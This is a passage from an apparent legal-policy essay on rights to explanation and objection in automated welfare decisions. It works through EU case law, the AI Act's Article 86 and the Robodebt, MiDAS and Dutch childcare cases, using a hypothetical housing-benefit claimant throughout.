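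This method suits a written formula. "With one more week of arrears, you would have received the payment" gives the neighbour something he can check against his rent account. It is harder to apply to a learned score. Suppose the council told Ruth that her risk score would have been 0.4 instead of 0.8 if she had been 45. She has no mistake to correct, because she is 71. The explanation might help her complain of age discrimination, but it would not help her with the savings.

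BEUC links the required level of detail to what the person needs to do next. It cites another ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court said that people should be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether going to court is worthwhile. This standard is demanding but sensible for benefit claimants, who without those facts may waste their own time and the tribunal's on a pointless appeal, or miss a good argument and lose money that the law entitles them to.

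Austrian law generally denied access if it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that a member state cannot decide the conflict between access and secrecy in advance, but also that CK was not automatically entitled to see everything. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and determines how much the person may see.

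A judge may therefore see a calculation that the person never does. That is much better than letting the company decide, but it weakens the person's position. A judge who looked at the council's data matching might notice nothing wrong with "account holder: R. Pell", since only Ruth and her sister know why the entry is misleading. A court should be especially reluctant to withhold facts about the person, because that person is often the only one who can correct them. The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact weights of a credit model.

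A public authority has a weaker claim to secrecy than a credit agency, which may lose business if rivals copy its method. A council faces no competition in providing housing benefit. If it bought the software, its supplier may have secrets to protect, but the council could have insisted on a right to explain individual results in the contract.

### BOSCO and the source code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court decided a case about BOSCO, a public authority's own software. BOSCO checks whether people qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked the government for information about the program, including its source code. The authorities released technical documents but not the code, and two lower courts accepted their intellectual property and security arguments for withholding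 it.

The Supreme Court overturned those rulings and ordered access to the code. It considered transparency especially important when a program determines people's access to social rights, and held that intellectual property does not give a public authority an absolute ground for refusing access. It also did not think the security risk justified keeping the whole code secret.

Source code and an explanation serve different people. If Ruth's council sent her 20,000 lines of code, she still would not know about the account. For the same reason, the Court of Justice did not regard a formula as an explanation. But a programmer working for a tenants' group could find the line that counts every account in an applicant's name, and might help hundreds of people who had never thought of appealing. Civio requested the code under Spain's freedom of information law, which anyone can use, whether or not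 software has made a decision about them.

Access to the code is also less necessary than the long dispute over it suggests. Before Civio had access to the code, it reported that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people, including some on widows' pensions. Good documentation and a set of test cases may reveal such a mistake sooner. But a serious check needs the code as well as the documentation, because a program may not work as documented. For a learned system, the code may contain little more than the training procedure, so an outsider would also need the trained model and suitable data to test it on.

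Civio waited about seven years for its ruling, so a right to source code is no help to someone with a month to challenge a refusal. The right can still improve a system that authorities use for decades.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Hybrid decisions fall outside the GDPR's right to an explanation if the official plays a real part in them, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of them. It applies when an authority or company makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

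The article does not contain the word "solely", so an official's involvement does not end the right. BEUC describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, but the article does not contain that word either. An official who read Ruth's file for an hour and gave some weight to a risk score would arguably have decided partly on the basis of the score. It is less clear whether the article applies if the score merely selected her claim for checking and the official then relied only on the bank data.

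The list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Article 86 applies only if the software is an "AI system", so, like the Italian law, it probably does not cover a program that only adds up savings and compares them with a limit.

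This leaves a large gap. If an official in Vienna gave a claim real consideration and then approved a refusal proposed by a simple program, neither the GDPR's right to an explanation nor Article 86 would apply. The claimant could rely only on the ordinary duty to give reasons and her right to a copy of her data. In Paris, the French duty would cover the same decision. It is not unusual for benefit offices to use simple programs and have an official make the final decision, so the French approach seems better for claimants than one that depends on how advanced the software is.

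A language model that summarises files is an AI system, but it could still fall outside Article 86 of the Act. Article 6 generally exempts a system from the high-risk category if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An office might classify the model's summaries as preparation, even if one of them left out Ruth's note about her sister. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so Article 86 would still cover many risk scores.

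Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A person subject to a solely automated decision therefore relies on the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. But the GDPR right usually does not apply to hybrid decisions, so Article 86 adds to people's rights there. In public administration, its more serious weakness is that it covers only listed AI systems.

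BEUC wants guidelines that encourage organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. Ruth's case supports the first proposal, because people rarely ask about a system they have not heard of. BEUC also recommends that people first obtain the explanation and, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to the national market surveillance authority. Such a complaint would do little for an individual claim, because under Article 85 the authority takes complaints into account in its supervision but has no duty to correct the decision.

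### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and changes the exceptions in Article 113. For the systems in Annex III, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right to an explanation is in Section 4 of Chapter IX. None of the exceptions covers that section, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case also reads the postponement as limited to Chapter III, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

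An authority that did not want to explain a decision in December 2026 would still have two arguments. The first is that Article 6(2), which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and has not started to apply. On this view, no listed system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

This argument is not very convincing. The list in Annex III already identifies the systems, and lawmakers could easily have added Article 86 to the exceptions if they had wanted to delay it. They justified the postponement by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the necessary authorities, but an office does not need a technical standard to tell someone what part a score played in the decision to refuse her benefit.

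The stronger argument comes from Article 111(2), which protects systems already in use. It provides that "this Regulation" applies to operators of older high-risk systems, including authorities that use them, only if the design changes significantly after the Chapter III rules start to apply. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A literal reading would let a benefits office that installed its system in 2025 and never redesigned it refuse Article 86 explanations until August 2030.

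The preamble suggests a narrower purpose, which is to let suppliers keep selling units of an existing model without new requirements or certificates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the grace period the same way. An explanation requires no change to the product, so this purpose gives little reason to delay it. But the provision refers to the whole Regulation and exempts only the ban on certain AI practices. Courts will have to choose between the wording and the purpose, and a claimant who asks for an explanation before 2030 cannot be sure of getting one.

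The postponement also delays an authority's duty under Article 26(11) to inform people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them. That duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it does not start until December 2027. Until then, people may have a right to an explanation of a system without any right under the AI Act to learn that the authority used it.

### Two refusal notices

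Suppose Ruth's council works at step 3 of the scale, where software prepares the refusal and an official approves it. It might send her this letter:

> Dear Ms Pell,
>
> We have assessed your claim for housing benefit under the relevant regulations. You do not qualify because your capital is too high. We use automated tools to help us make fair and accurate decisions. You must now repay £600. If you disagree, you may ask us to reconsider or appeal within one month.

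Everything in the letter is true, and it even mentions automation and the right to appeal. Yet Ruth could not write a useful reply to it. The council could send the same letter to someone who had £50,000 in the bank and had lied about it. A usable letter might read:

> Dear Ms Pell, we have refused your claim for housing benefit because we counted £19,500 of savings as yours, and the limit is £16,000. You told us about £5,200. On 3 November our software compared your form with bank data and found an account in your name, ending 4417, with £14,300 in it. It added the two amounts and proposed a refusal. An officer approved the refusal but did not check who owns the money. Our software treats money in an account as belonging to the person named on it. If the £14,300 is not yours, your savings are below the limit and this reason for refusal no longer applies. You can show this with, for example,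 bank statements and a letter from the owner. You have until 14 December to write to us. An officer who has not worked on your claim will read your evidence and can change the decision. We will not collect the £600 before then. You can also appeal to an independent tribunal without asking us first.

The account number and balance show Ruth what to dispute. The sentence about the assumption matters just as much, because without it she might think the council had evidence of ownership. The letter also tells her that removing the account would change the result, the kind of comparison the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. She can see that nobody has considered her explanation yet, and that the next reader will have the power to accept it.

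The council could write this without revealing any code or trade secrets. Its software already holds the figures, so a template could insert most of them. The council would find the sentence about the officer hardest to include, because Ruth could use it to argue that no human had taken a meaningful part in the decision. Few authorities will volunteer such a sentence, which is a good reason for the law to require it. Even under the French duty, an authority must explain the algorithm's contribution only if the person asks.

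The council might worry that dishonest claimants would learn from the letter to say their savings belong to a sister. This concern is reasonable for risk scores, since people who know what raises a score may be able to avoid it. It is weaker here because the rule that only a person's own savings count is already public, and the council can ask for evidence of who paid the money in and who has been spending it.

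## What happens when thousands of people must object

Even with a clear refusal letter, Ruth Pell has to open it, find her sister's bank statements and write to the council in time. If the rule about accounts has affected 3,000 tenants, each of them has to do the same, and the council will correct only the claims of those who do. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have made mistakes on this scale. Software made many of the decisions alone in Australia and Michigan, while in the Netherlands it mainly picked out files for officials to decide.

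### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, began comparing people's declared earnings with tax office data long before it automated the work. The comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. In 2016 an online system took over much of this work, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn's (2017) report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the system sent people requests to confirm or correct their earnings when there was a mismatch. If they did not answer, or left gaps, it filled the gaps with an average taken from the tax data and calculated a debt. The department planned 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17, 39 times the number staff had investigated each year.

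The system wrongly divided a person's earnings evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had reported, as barnoldlaw (2023), an Australian law blog, explains. Australian law based the benefit on what the person really earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefit for six months. If the employer had reported a full year, the system would spread the money over 26 fortnights and treat him as having earned A$500 in each, including those in which he earned nothing. It would then demand some of his benefit back.

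Centrelink planned for staff to help people it had identified as vulnerable, so the scheme as a whole was at step 4 of the five-step scale. For anyone else who didn't reply, the software decided alone. In the year before the launch, officials had applied the same averaging method by hand to 100,000 mismatches. An average worked out by an official was no better as evidence of a debt than one worked out by the software.

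People could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, but many had trouble getting that far. The department left its compliance helpline number out of the first letters, and many people did not realise that it would average their earnings unless they entered them fortnight by fortnight. It had also stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so people had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. If they did not respond, the system added a 10% recovery fee.

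The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. Centrelink sent debt notices under the new system to 126,571 people in 2016. The periods overlap only partly, and some people will have gone to the tribunal instead, but very few of those affected complained to the office best placed to examine the whole scheme.

Some people who objected won on grounds that applied to everyone with the same kind of debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Others with such debts could not learn about these rulings, because the hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. The department did not appeal. It dropped or recalculated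 a debt when it had to and kept collecting from everyone else. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the senior official in charge of internal reviews later admitted she had never read a key ruling from 2017. In a judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the Federal Court concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them.

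Glenn's investigation was another missed chance. He criticised the letters, the fee and the lack of help, and the department made changes. But he was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. He found that the system followed its own rules but did not examine whether the law allowed them, a question Carney had answered a few weeks earlier.

The department stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019. By then it had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had repaid almost A$752 million, according to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*. A group action was settled in 2020. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, puts the refunds at more than A$720 million and the compensation paid at almost A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay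 a further A$475 million in compensation, after a public inquiry heard evidence of what officials had known.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and publication of important first-level tribunal rulings. The Australian Government accepted 56, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Since October 2024 a new tribunal has had to publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, so a ruling like Carney's should no longer stay private. The Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) shows that the council was still working out how to finalise the report of its inquiry into how people challenge benefit decisions.

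### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with other records, such as employers' wage reports, and could then find that a person had committed fraud. After a fraud finding, the agency demanded penalties as well as repayment of the benefits. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, although he had been entitled to everything he received.

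In 2017 the agency reviewed the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) breaks down the results by how the agency first decided each case. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
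|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,170 |
| By software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,940 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

These figures are more complete than the often-quoted 93% error rate, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) traces to a review of only some of the cases. However, in most of the reversed cases, the agency was right that the person had been overpaid but wrong that they had meant to cheat. A mismatch between two records can reveal an overpayment, but it is weak evidence of what the person intended.

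An investigator could have asked, and the lower reversal rate in cases with investigators suggests that they did some good, though the agency may have sent them the cases in which fraud was more likely anyway. Still, the agency later withdrew nearly half of the findings in which they took part. Automation bias, a shortage of time or a poor understanding of what counts as fraud may explain some of these.

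Claimants could protest and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, but many never knew they needed to. Teddy Broe had stopped claiming and no longer checked the online account where the agency sent his notices. By the time he wrote in April 2015, the deadline had long passed. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late, but decided in his favour that November. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time.

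Bauserman protested on time through the agency's website. His case went to the hearings office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund even though nobody had dealt with his protest. Three months later the agency declared its own findings void and returned the money. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. An advocate told the station that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to learn on arrival that their cases had been dismissed.

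Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that the ordinary appeals procedure was a sufficient remedy. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could claim damages from the state for taking their property without due process. At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not rule on how MiDAS had treated each of them. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement the same year.

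### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the exact amount with the tax authority afterwards. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had for a time used whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and considered this discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported that officials received no explanation of what had caused a high score.

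The model was used only at step 1, and officials carried out the later steps. If a parent could not account for a small part of the childcare costs, or had left out a signature, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back. For some families this came to tens of thousands of euros. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped paying parents who used it, even those they had no individual evidence against. They also refused ordinary instalment plans to people they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

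These parents had better formal routes of objection than most people described here. They could ask for an internal review, go to a district court and appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. But the reviews often took far longer than the law allowed, and officials left relevant documents out of the files they sent to judges. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate parents in a group of 232 families, but her managers did not act on her memo. Later that year the National Ombudsman described the treatment of these families as disproportionately harsh.

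A parent who reached the Council of State usually still lost. Until October 2019 the court read the statute as requiring repayment in full, however small the parent's mistake. It was independent and could have annulled the demands, but it agreed with the tax authority about the law. In 2021 it acknowledged that it should have changed its interpretation sooner. The Dutch case is therefore hard to describe as a failure of automation. A biased score decided which parents officials looked at, but people then applied a rule that was ruinous for almost any parent they caught.

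*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and a 2022 act gave the compensation a legal basis. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Parents had to apply to the government to be recognised as victims. Roughly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them.

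### How many people object, and how many win

In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period of the review. If those and the 62,784 unappealed cases were the total, about 7% of people's cases went to appeal. The state auditor found that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, so people who appealed had an excellent chance of success.

Australian success rates were lower in more ordinary years but still substantial. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* gives the outcomes of first-level tribunal reviews about social security payments.

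| Year | Reviews received | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 8,831 | 23% |
| 2021–22 | 6,694 | 26% |
| 2022–23 | 7,433 | 26% |
| 2023–24 | 4,741 | 49% |

The jump in the last year reflects rulings on "income apportionment", another way of spreading earnings over time, which the agency used until December 2020 and was later found to be unlawful. Centrelink's parent agency processed about 3.7 million claims in 2023–24, or roughly 780 for each review. That ratio doesn't show how many wronged people stayed silent, because most claimants probably got what they asked for. Estimating that would require the number of unfavourable decisions and the outcomes of internal reviews, but the agency does not publish those outcomes.

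The success rate among people who object is also a poor guide to the error rate across all decisions. People with good evidence are more likely to go to a tribunal, so a success rate of 26% does not mean that a quarter of all decisions are wrong. The success rate can also understate the error rate, if the people with the strongest cases are the ones who cannot cope with the procedure.

Most people who challenge Australian benefit decisions at the tribunal have no lawyer. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering the Robodebt letters. Others started to object but gave up. People told inquiries that officials had refused them a formal internal review or steered them into a less formal reassessment. The agency aims to finish 70%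 of reviews within 49 days but has no legal deadline, and National Legal Aid's *Submission to Administrative Review Council Social Security Inquiry* (2025) reports that some take years. A person who is short of money may reasonably decide that paying A$1,000 is easier than objecting.

The Finnish researchers Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko argue that relying on objections turns citizens into quality controllers of automated systems. This description fits Robodebt closely. Centrelink saved money by no longer collecting payslips itself. Benefit recipients had to do that work unpaid, and the penalty for not doing it was a debt. Ordinary quality controllers can report a fault to someone who can repair the machine, but a recipient who won at the tribunal had only her own debt corrected.

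### The errors that remain

A short formula shows how much objections can achieve. Let N be the number of decisions and e the share of them that are wrong. Let a be the share of wronged people who object, and s the share of those objections that succeed. The errors that remain are

N × e × (1 − a × s)

Suppose an authority makes 100,000 decisions and gets 3,000 (3%) wrong. If 10% of the wronged people object, it receives 300 objections. If 80% of those succeed, the authority corrects 240 errors and 2,760 remain. The next table changes one figure at a time.

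| Change | Errors made | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 240 | 2,760 |
| Every objection by a wronged person succeeds | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Twice as many wronged people object | 3,000 | 480 | 2,520 |
| Half as many decisions are wrong | 1,500 | 120 | 1,380 |

Halving the error rate would do far more than improving the reviewers or helping more people object. Even perfect reviewers would make little difference here, because they would still see only 300 of the 3,000 cases. Better letters and more legal help could double the number of objections, but most errors would still go uncorrected.

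The formula can be applied to Michigan. If 92% of the 4,955 appeals succeeded, they corrected about 4,560 wrong findings. The agency's later review reversed about 44,100 more, so appeals would have caught about 9% of the known errors, close to the 8% in the invented example. The estimate is rough because the auditor's figure may cover a slightly different set of appeals, and an agency under new leadership may have judged old cases more generously than a court would.

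The average objection rate also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose half of the 3,000 wronged people have help from family or an advice centre. If 16% of them object and only 4% of the other half do, with the same success rate, 1,308 errors remain in the first group and 1,452 in the second. The total is still 2,760, but the people with help get four times as many corrections.

The formula assumes that a successful objection corrects only one case. That was true of Robodebt for more than two years after Carney's first ruling, and this limit is what an authority can most easily change. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) points out that automation in fields such as tax and social security is system-wide, so one defect can violate the rights of a great many people. The wrong decisions also have a common cause and often leave a common trace in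 the records.

### Reopening similar cases

When Ruth wins, the council could find and review every other refusal that depended on an account the applicant had not listed. If 2,000 of the 2,760 remaining errors came from that rule and the council corrected them all, 760 would be left, and none of the 2,000 tenants would have to write a letter.

Michigan's 2017 review did this for its unappealed fraud cases, and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In October 2022, the Australian government closed almost 200,000 reviews of possible benefit debts. About 73,000 of the people under review had never been told about it, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt victims action royal commission report* (2023), so they could not have objected.

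Reopening Michigan's 62,784 cases at half an hour each would occupy one full-time official for about 18 years. The work takes much less staff time when a computer can recalculate the result, as with a wrong formula, than when someone has to ask each person a question, such as who owns certain savings. Reopening cases may also leave some people worse off. Glenn noted that averaging had sometimes produced a smaller debt than the true earnings would have. An authority could promise to change old decisions only in the person's favour, but some overpayments would then go uncollected.

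The larger difficulty is that the authority has to agree that it made a mistake. In August 2024 an Australian tribunal decision cast doubt on the method the social services department was using to recalculate old apportionment debts. In October the department announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own interpretation of the law. An authority may honestly believe a tribunal is wrong, but unless it gets a higher court to settle the point, thousands of people are left with a result that an independent body has questioned. The Royal Commission proposed that officials track important rulings and bring them to senior staff, which would at least stop an authority from ignoring such a ruling by accident.

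### Group actions

A group action lets one court deal with a complaint that many people share, and it can succeed even if the authority admits no wrongdoing. The Robodebt action got refunds for hundreds of thousands of people, few of whom would have sued on their own over a debt of one or two thousand dollars.

The Michigan class action shows how long such a case can take and how few people it may pay. Bauserman filed it in September 2015, and the court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, as the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people had six months to act from when they first lost property. One of the three named plaintiffs dropped out as a result, and the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment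 fraud* (2022) confirms that the ruling reduced the number of people who could be paid. Errors had led to about 40,000 wrong accusations, but only people who had been made to pay without a hearing qualified, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The lawyers received 9,989 submissions, and just over 3,000 people got money, WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reported.

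A group action may still require each member to act. In a second Michigan case, *Saunders*, the agency had ordered people to repay pandemic benefits before it established whether they had protested in time. The case led to a $55 million fund, but people had to file a claim to receive compensation. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) advised them to check their online accounts regularly for a message about it. Someone like Broe, who had stopped looking at his account, could have missed the compensation just as he had missed the accusation. More than 23,000 people stood to receive an average of just over $1,400 each when the court set a final hearing for April 2025, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

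### Making the authority prove the debt

Before 2016, Centrelink investigated a mismatch by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt in effect reversed the burden of proof, because a person who could not produce payslips was assessed on their average income. If the authority must prove a debt before demanding the money, failing to respond no longer counts against a person. The student in the example would owe nothing until somebody had checked when he earned his A$13,000.

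This protects people who never open the letter, which no right of appeal can do. It also costs more than any other remedy here. Centrelink could afford to investigate only about one mismatch in 15 this way, so it would not have pursued most people, including some who did owe money. A legislature might accept that for small debts, but less readily for large ones.

The rule suits debts and withdrawals of benefit better than new claims. For the £600, Ruth's council would have to show that the savings were hers, and an entry with her name on it would be weak evidence. For her claim itself, Ruth knows far more about the account than the council does, and applicants could easily deceive a council that had to disprove everything they said about their savings. A reasonable compromise would be to require the council to ask her about a disputed fact before relying on it, and to let it refuse the claim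 if she didn't answer.

### Pausing collection

Bauserman lost his tax refund three months before the agency admitted its mistake. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian agency not begin or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this. Like suspensive effect, this rule helps only people who object. An authority can help more people by halting collection for everyone as soon as it has good reason to suspect a fault affecting many cases.

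A general pause stops the harm from growing while the authority finds out what went wrong, though it doesn't correct any decisions. If the decisions turn out to be right, the authority has lost time and perhaps some money, since people move away or spend what they owe.

A decision to pause an automated system also has to take effect in the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* concerns a later Australian system that automatically cancelled jobseekers' income support, although the law required their circumstances to be considered. It had affected 964 people. On 4 July 2024 the head of the department decided to pause the cancellations, but the system then cancelled another 45 people's payments.

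### Checking a sample of refusals

All of these remedies depend on someone noticing the fault first. If nobody wins an objection, or the authority ignores a successful one, the authority can still find errors by having officials decide a random sample of cases again. If the 100,000 decisions are all refusals, a sample of 500 should contain about 15 wrong ones. If ten of those involve a relative's account, the officials know which rule to check and which cases to reopen. At an hour a file, one official could review the sample in a little over three months. Lyons and colleagues likewise suggest that audits, which measure a system against goals set in advance, may work better than individual challenges for systemic faults.

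The sample must be random. Checking only the refusals that people complain about would bring back the problem in the formula, and checking only those with unusual features would miss an error like Ruth's, which looks normal. The officials must also be free to phone people, because the decisive fact may not be in the file.

A sample of 500 files can miss rare errors. A fault that affects 50 people in 100,000 would probably not appear in the sample, even if all 50 lost their homes because of it. An objection from one of them may be the only warning the authority gets, which is a reason to check each objection for signs that the same fault affected other people.

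A check also doesn't help if the checkers apply the wrong law. An official who re-examined a sample of Dutch repayment demands before October 2019 would have found most of them correct, because the highest court said they were. Glenn reached a similar conclusion about the Robodebt calculations. Authorities therefore need someone outside the programme, with legal training and access to the tribunal's decisions, to ask periodically whether the rule itself is lawful. Palmen did this for the Dutch tax authority without being asked, and her memo stayed in a file for more than three years.

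## Should the right to object grow stronger as the official's role shrinks?

Ruth Pell can ask for a reconsideration and appeal to a tribunal whether an official or a program refused her claim. If nobody read her file before the refusal letter went out, she might deserve more than that. On what can be called the compensation view, she should have extra rights because no official took part. On the stakes view, her rights should depend on how much she could lose. On the influence view, everyone whose case was shaped by software should have the same rights. On the sufficiency view, ordinary administrative law is already enough.

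### Making up for the missing official

An official who reads a claim before deciding it gives the applicant some protection, because the official may notice a fact that looks wrong and ask about it. Full automation removes this protection, so under the compensation view the authority must provide something in its place. Ferrari Zumbini proposes strict checks before use, including transparent code, rigorous testing and limits on where the authority uses the system. She also proposes easier ways to contest a decision and regular automatic reviews of the results. Finland has put part of this idea into law by making internal review a condition of most automated decisions.

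This view suits Ruth's case at step 5 of the scale, where nobody at the council could have asked about her sister before the refusal. It is also fairer, because otherwise the council would keep the savings from automation while tenants like Ruth bore the losses from its mistakes. If the council saves £200,000 a year by no longer paying people to read claims, it can afford to spend some of that money on finding the mistakes those people would have caught.

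But the official might not have caught any mistakes. Suppose officials at one council wrongly refuse 8% of claims, and software at another wrongly refuses 3%. The compensation view gives more rights to people at the second council, who are less likely to need them. Its supporters can reply that the extra rights also make up for not having been heard, since an official might have asked a question. This is a good reply if officials at the first council ask questions. If they approve refusals as quickly as the Polish job centre staff approved profiles, their applicants have not been heard either.

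The view also gives authorities a reason to add meaningless signatures. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for rulings on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee who agreed would sign the decision, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Referees could reject a recommendation, but they would have little time to find a reason to do so.

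Ferrari Zumbini's own rules for hybrid decisions have a similar weakness. Officials must explain why they depart from a score, but if they agree with it they need only cite the algorithm's criteria. Agreeing is therefore less work, as it was in Poland.

The best remedy is to treat a decision as automated unless the authority can show that an official considered it. A signature alone would not be enough. Ruth's council would have to produce its log, and she would get the extra rights if nobody had opened her file. The council might still have officials open every file for two minutes without reading it, so a regulator would have to check more than the log.

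Extra rights after the decision also help only the people who use them, and few people in Michigan did. Ferrari Zumbini's automatic reviews of results would therefore do more than an easier objection procedure.

### What the person could lose

A wrong refusal leaves Ruth without her rent money whether an official or a program made the mistake. If the right to object exists to prevent harm, it makes sense for its strength to depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Canada takes this approach when it grades federal systems by the effects of their decisions. Long before authorities used learned systems, the US Supreme Court developed a test that also considers the stakes.

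The case was *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain, and later also had diabetes. A state agency reviewed his health and wrote that it meant to stop the payments. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, but the agency stopped them anyway. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first. In the opinion, which the Social Security Administration reproduces, the Court weighed three factors:

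1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that further safeguards would take

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before an authority stopped someone's welfare payments, because the person might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Disability benefits did not depend on need, so the Court expected most recipients to have some other support, although a final decision could take more than a year. It also thought doctors' reports were a fairly reliable basis for disability decisions, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. The Court was also concerned that more hearings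 would cost money that might otherwise go to people who deserved it.

None of the three factors depends on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Automation matters only if it changes the risk of error or the burden of preventing it, so an authority cannot reduce its duties just by adding an official's signature.

### Ruth's claim under the Mathews test

The test is part of American constitutional law and does not bind an English council. It also arose from a case about a benefit that someone was already receiving, whereas Ruth was applying for one. The part of her case closest to Eldridge's is the £600 that the council paid her and now wants back. The three factors still help to work out what she should get at different steps of the scale.

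Suppose the safeguard is that someone must call the applicant before the council refuses a claim where the form and the bank data disagree. The council has 1,000 such claims a year, and in 100 of them the money in the account belongs to somebody else. Each call costs £10 in staff time and always reveals who owns the money.

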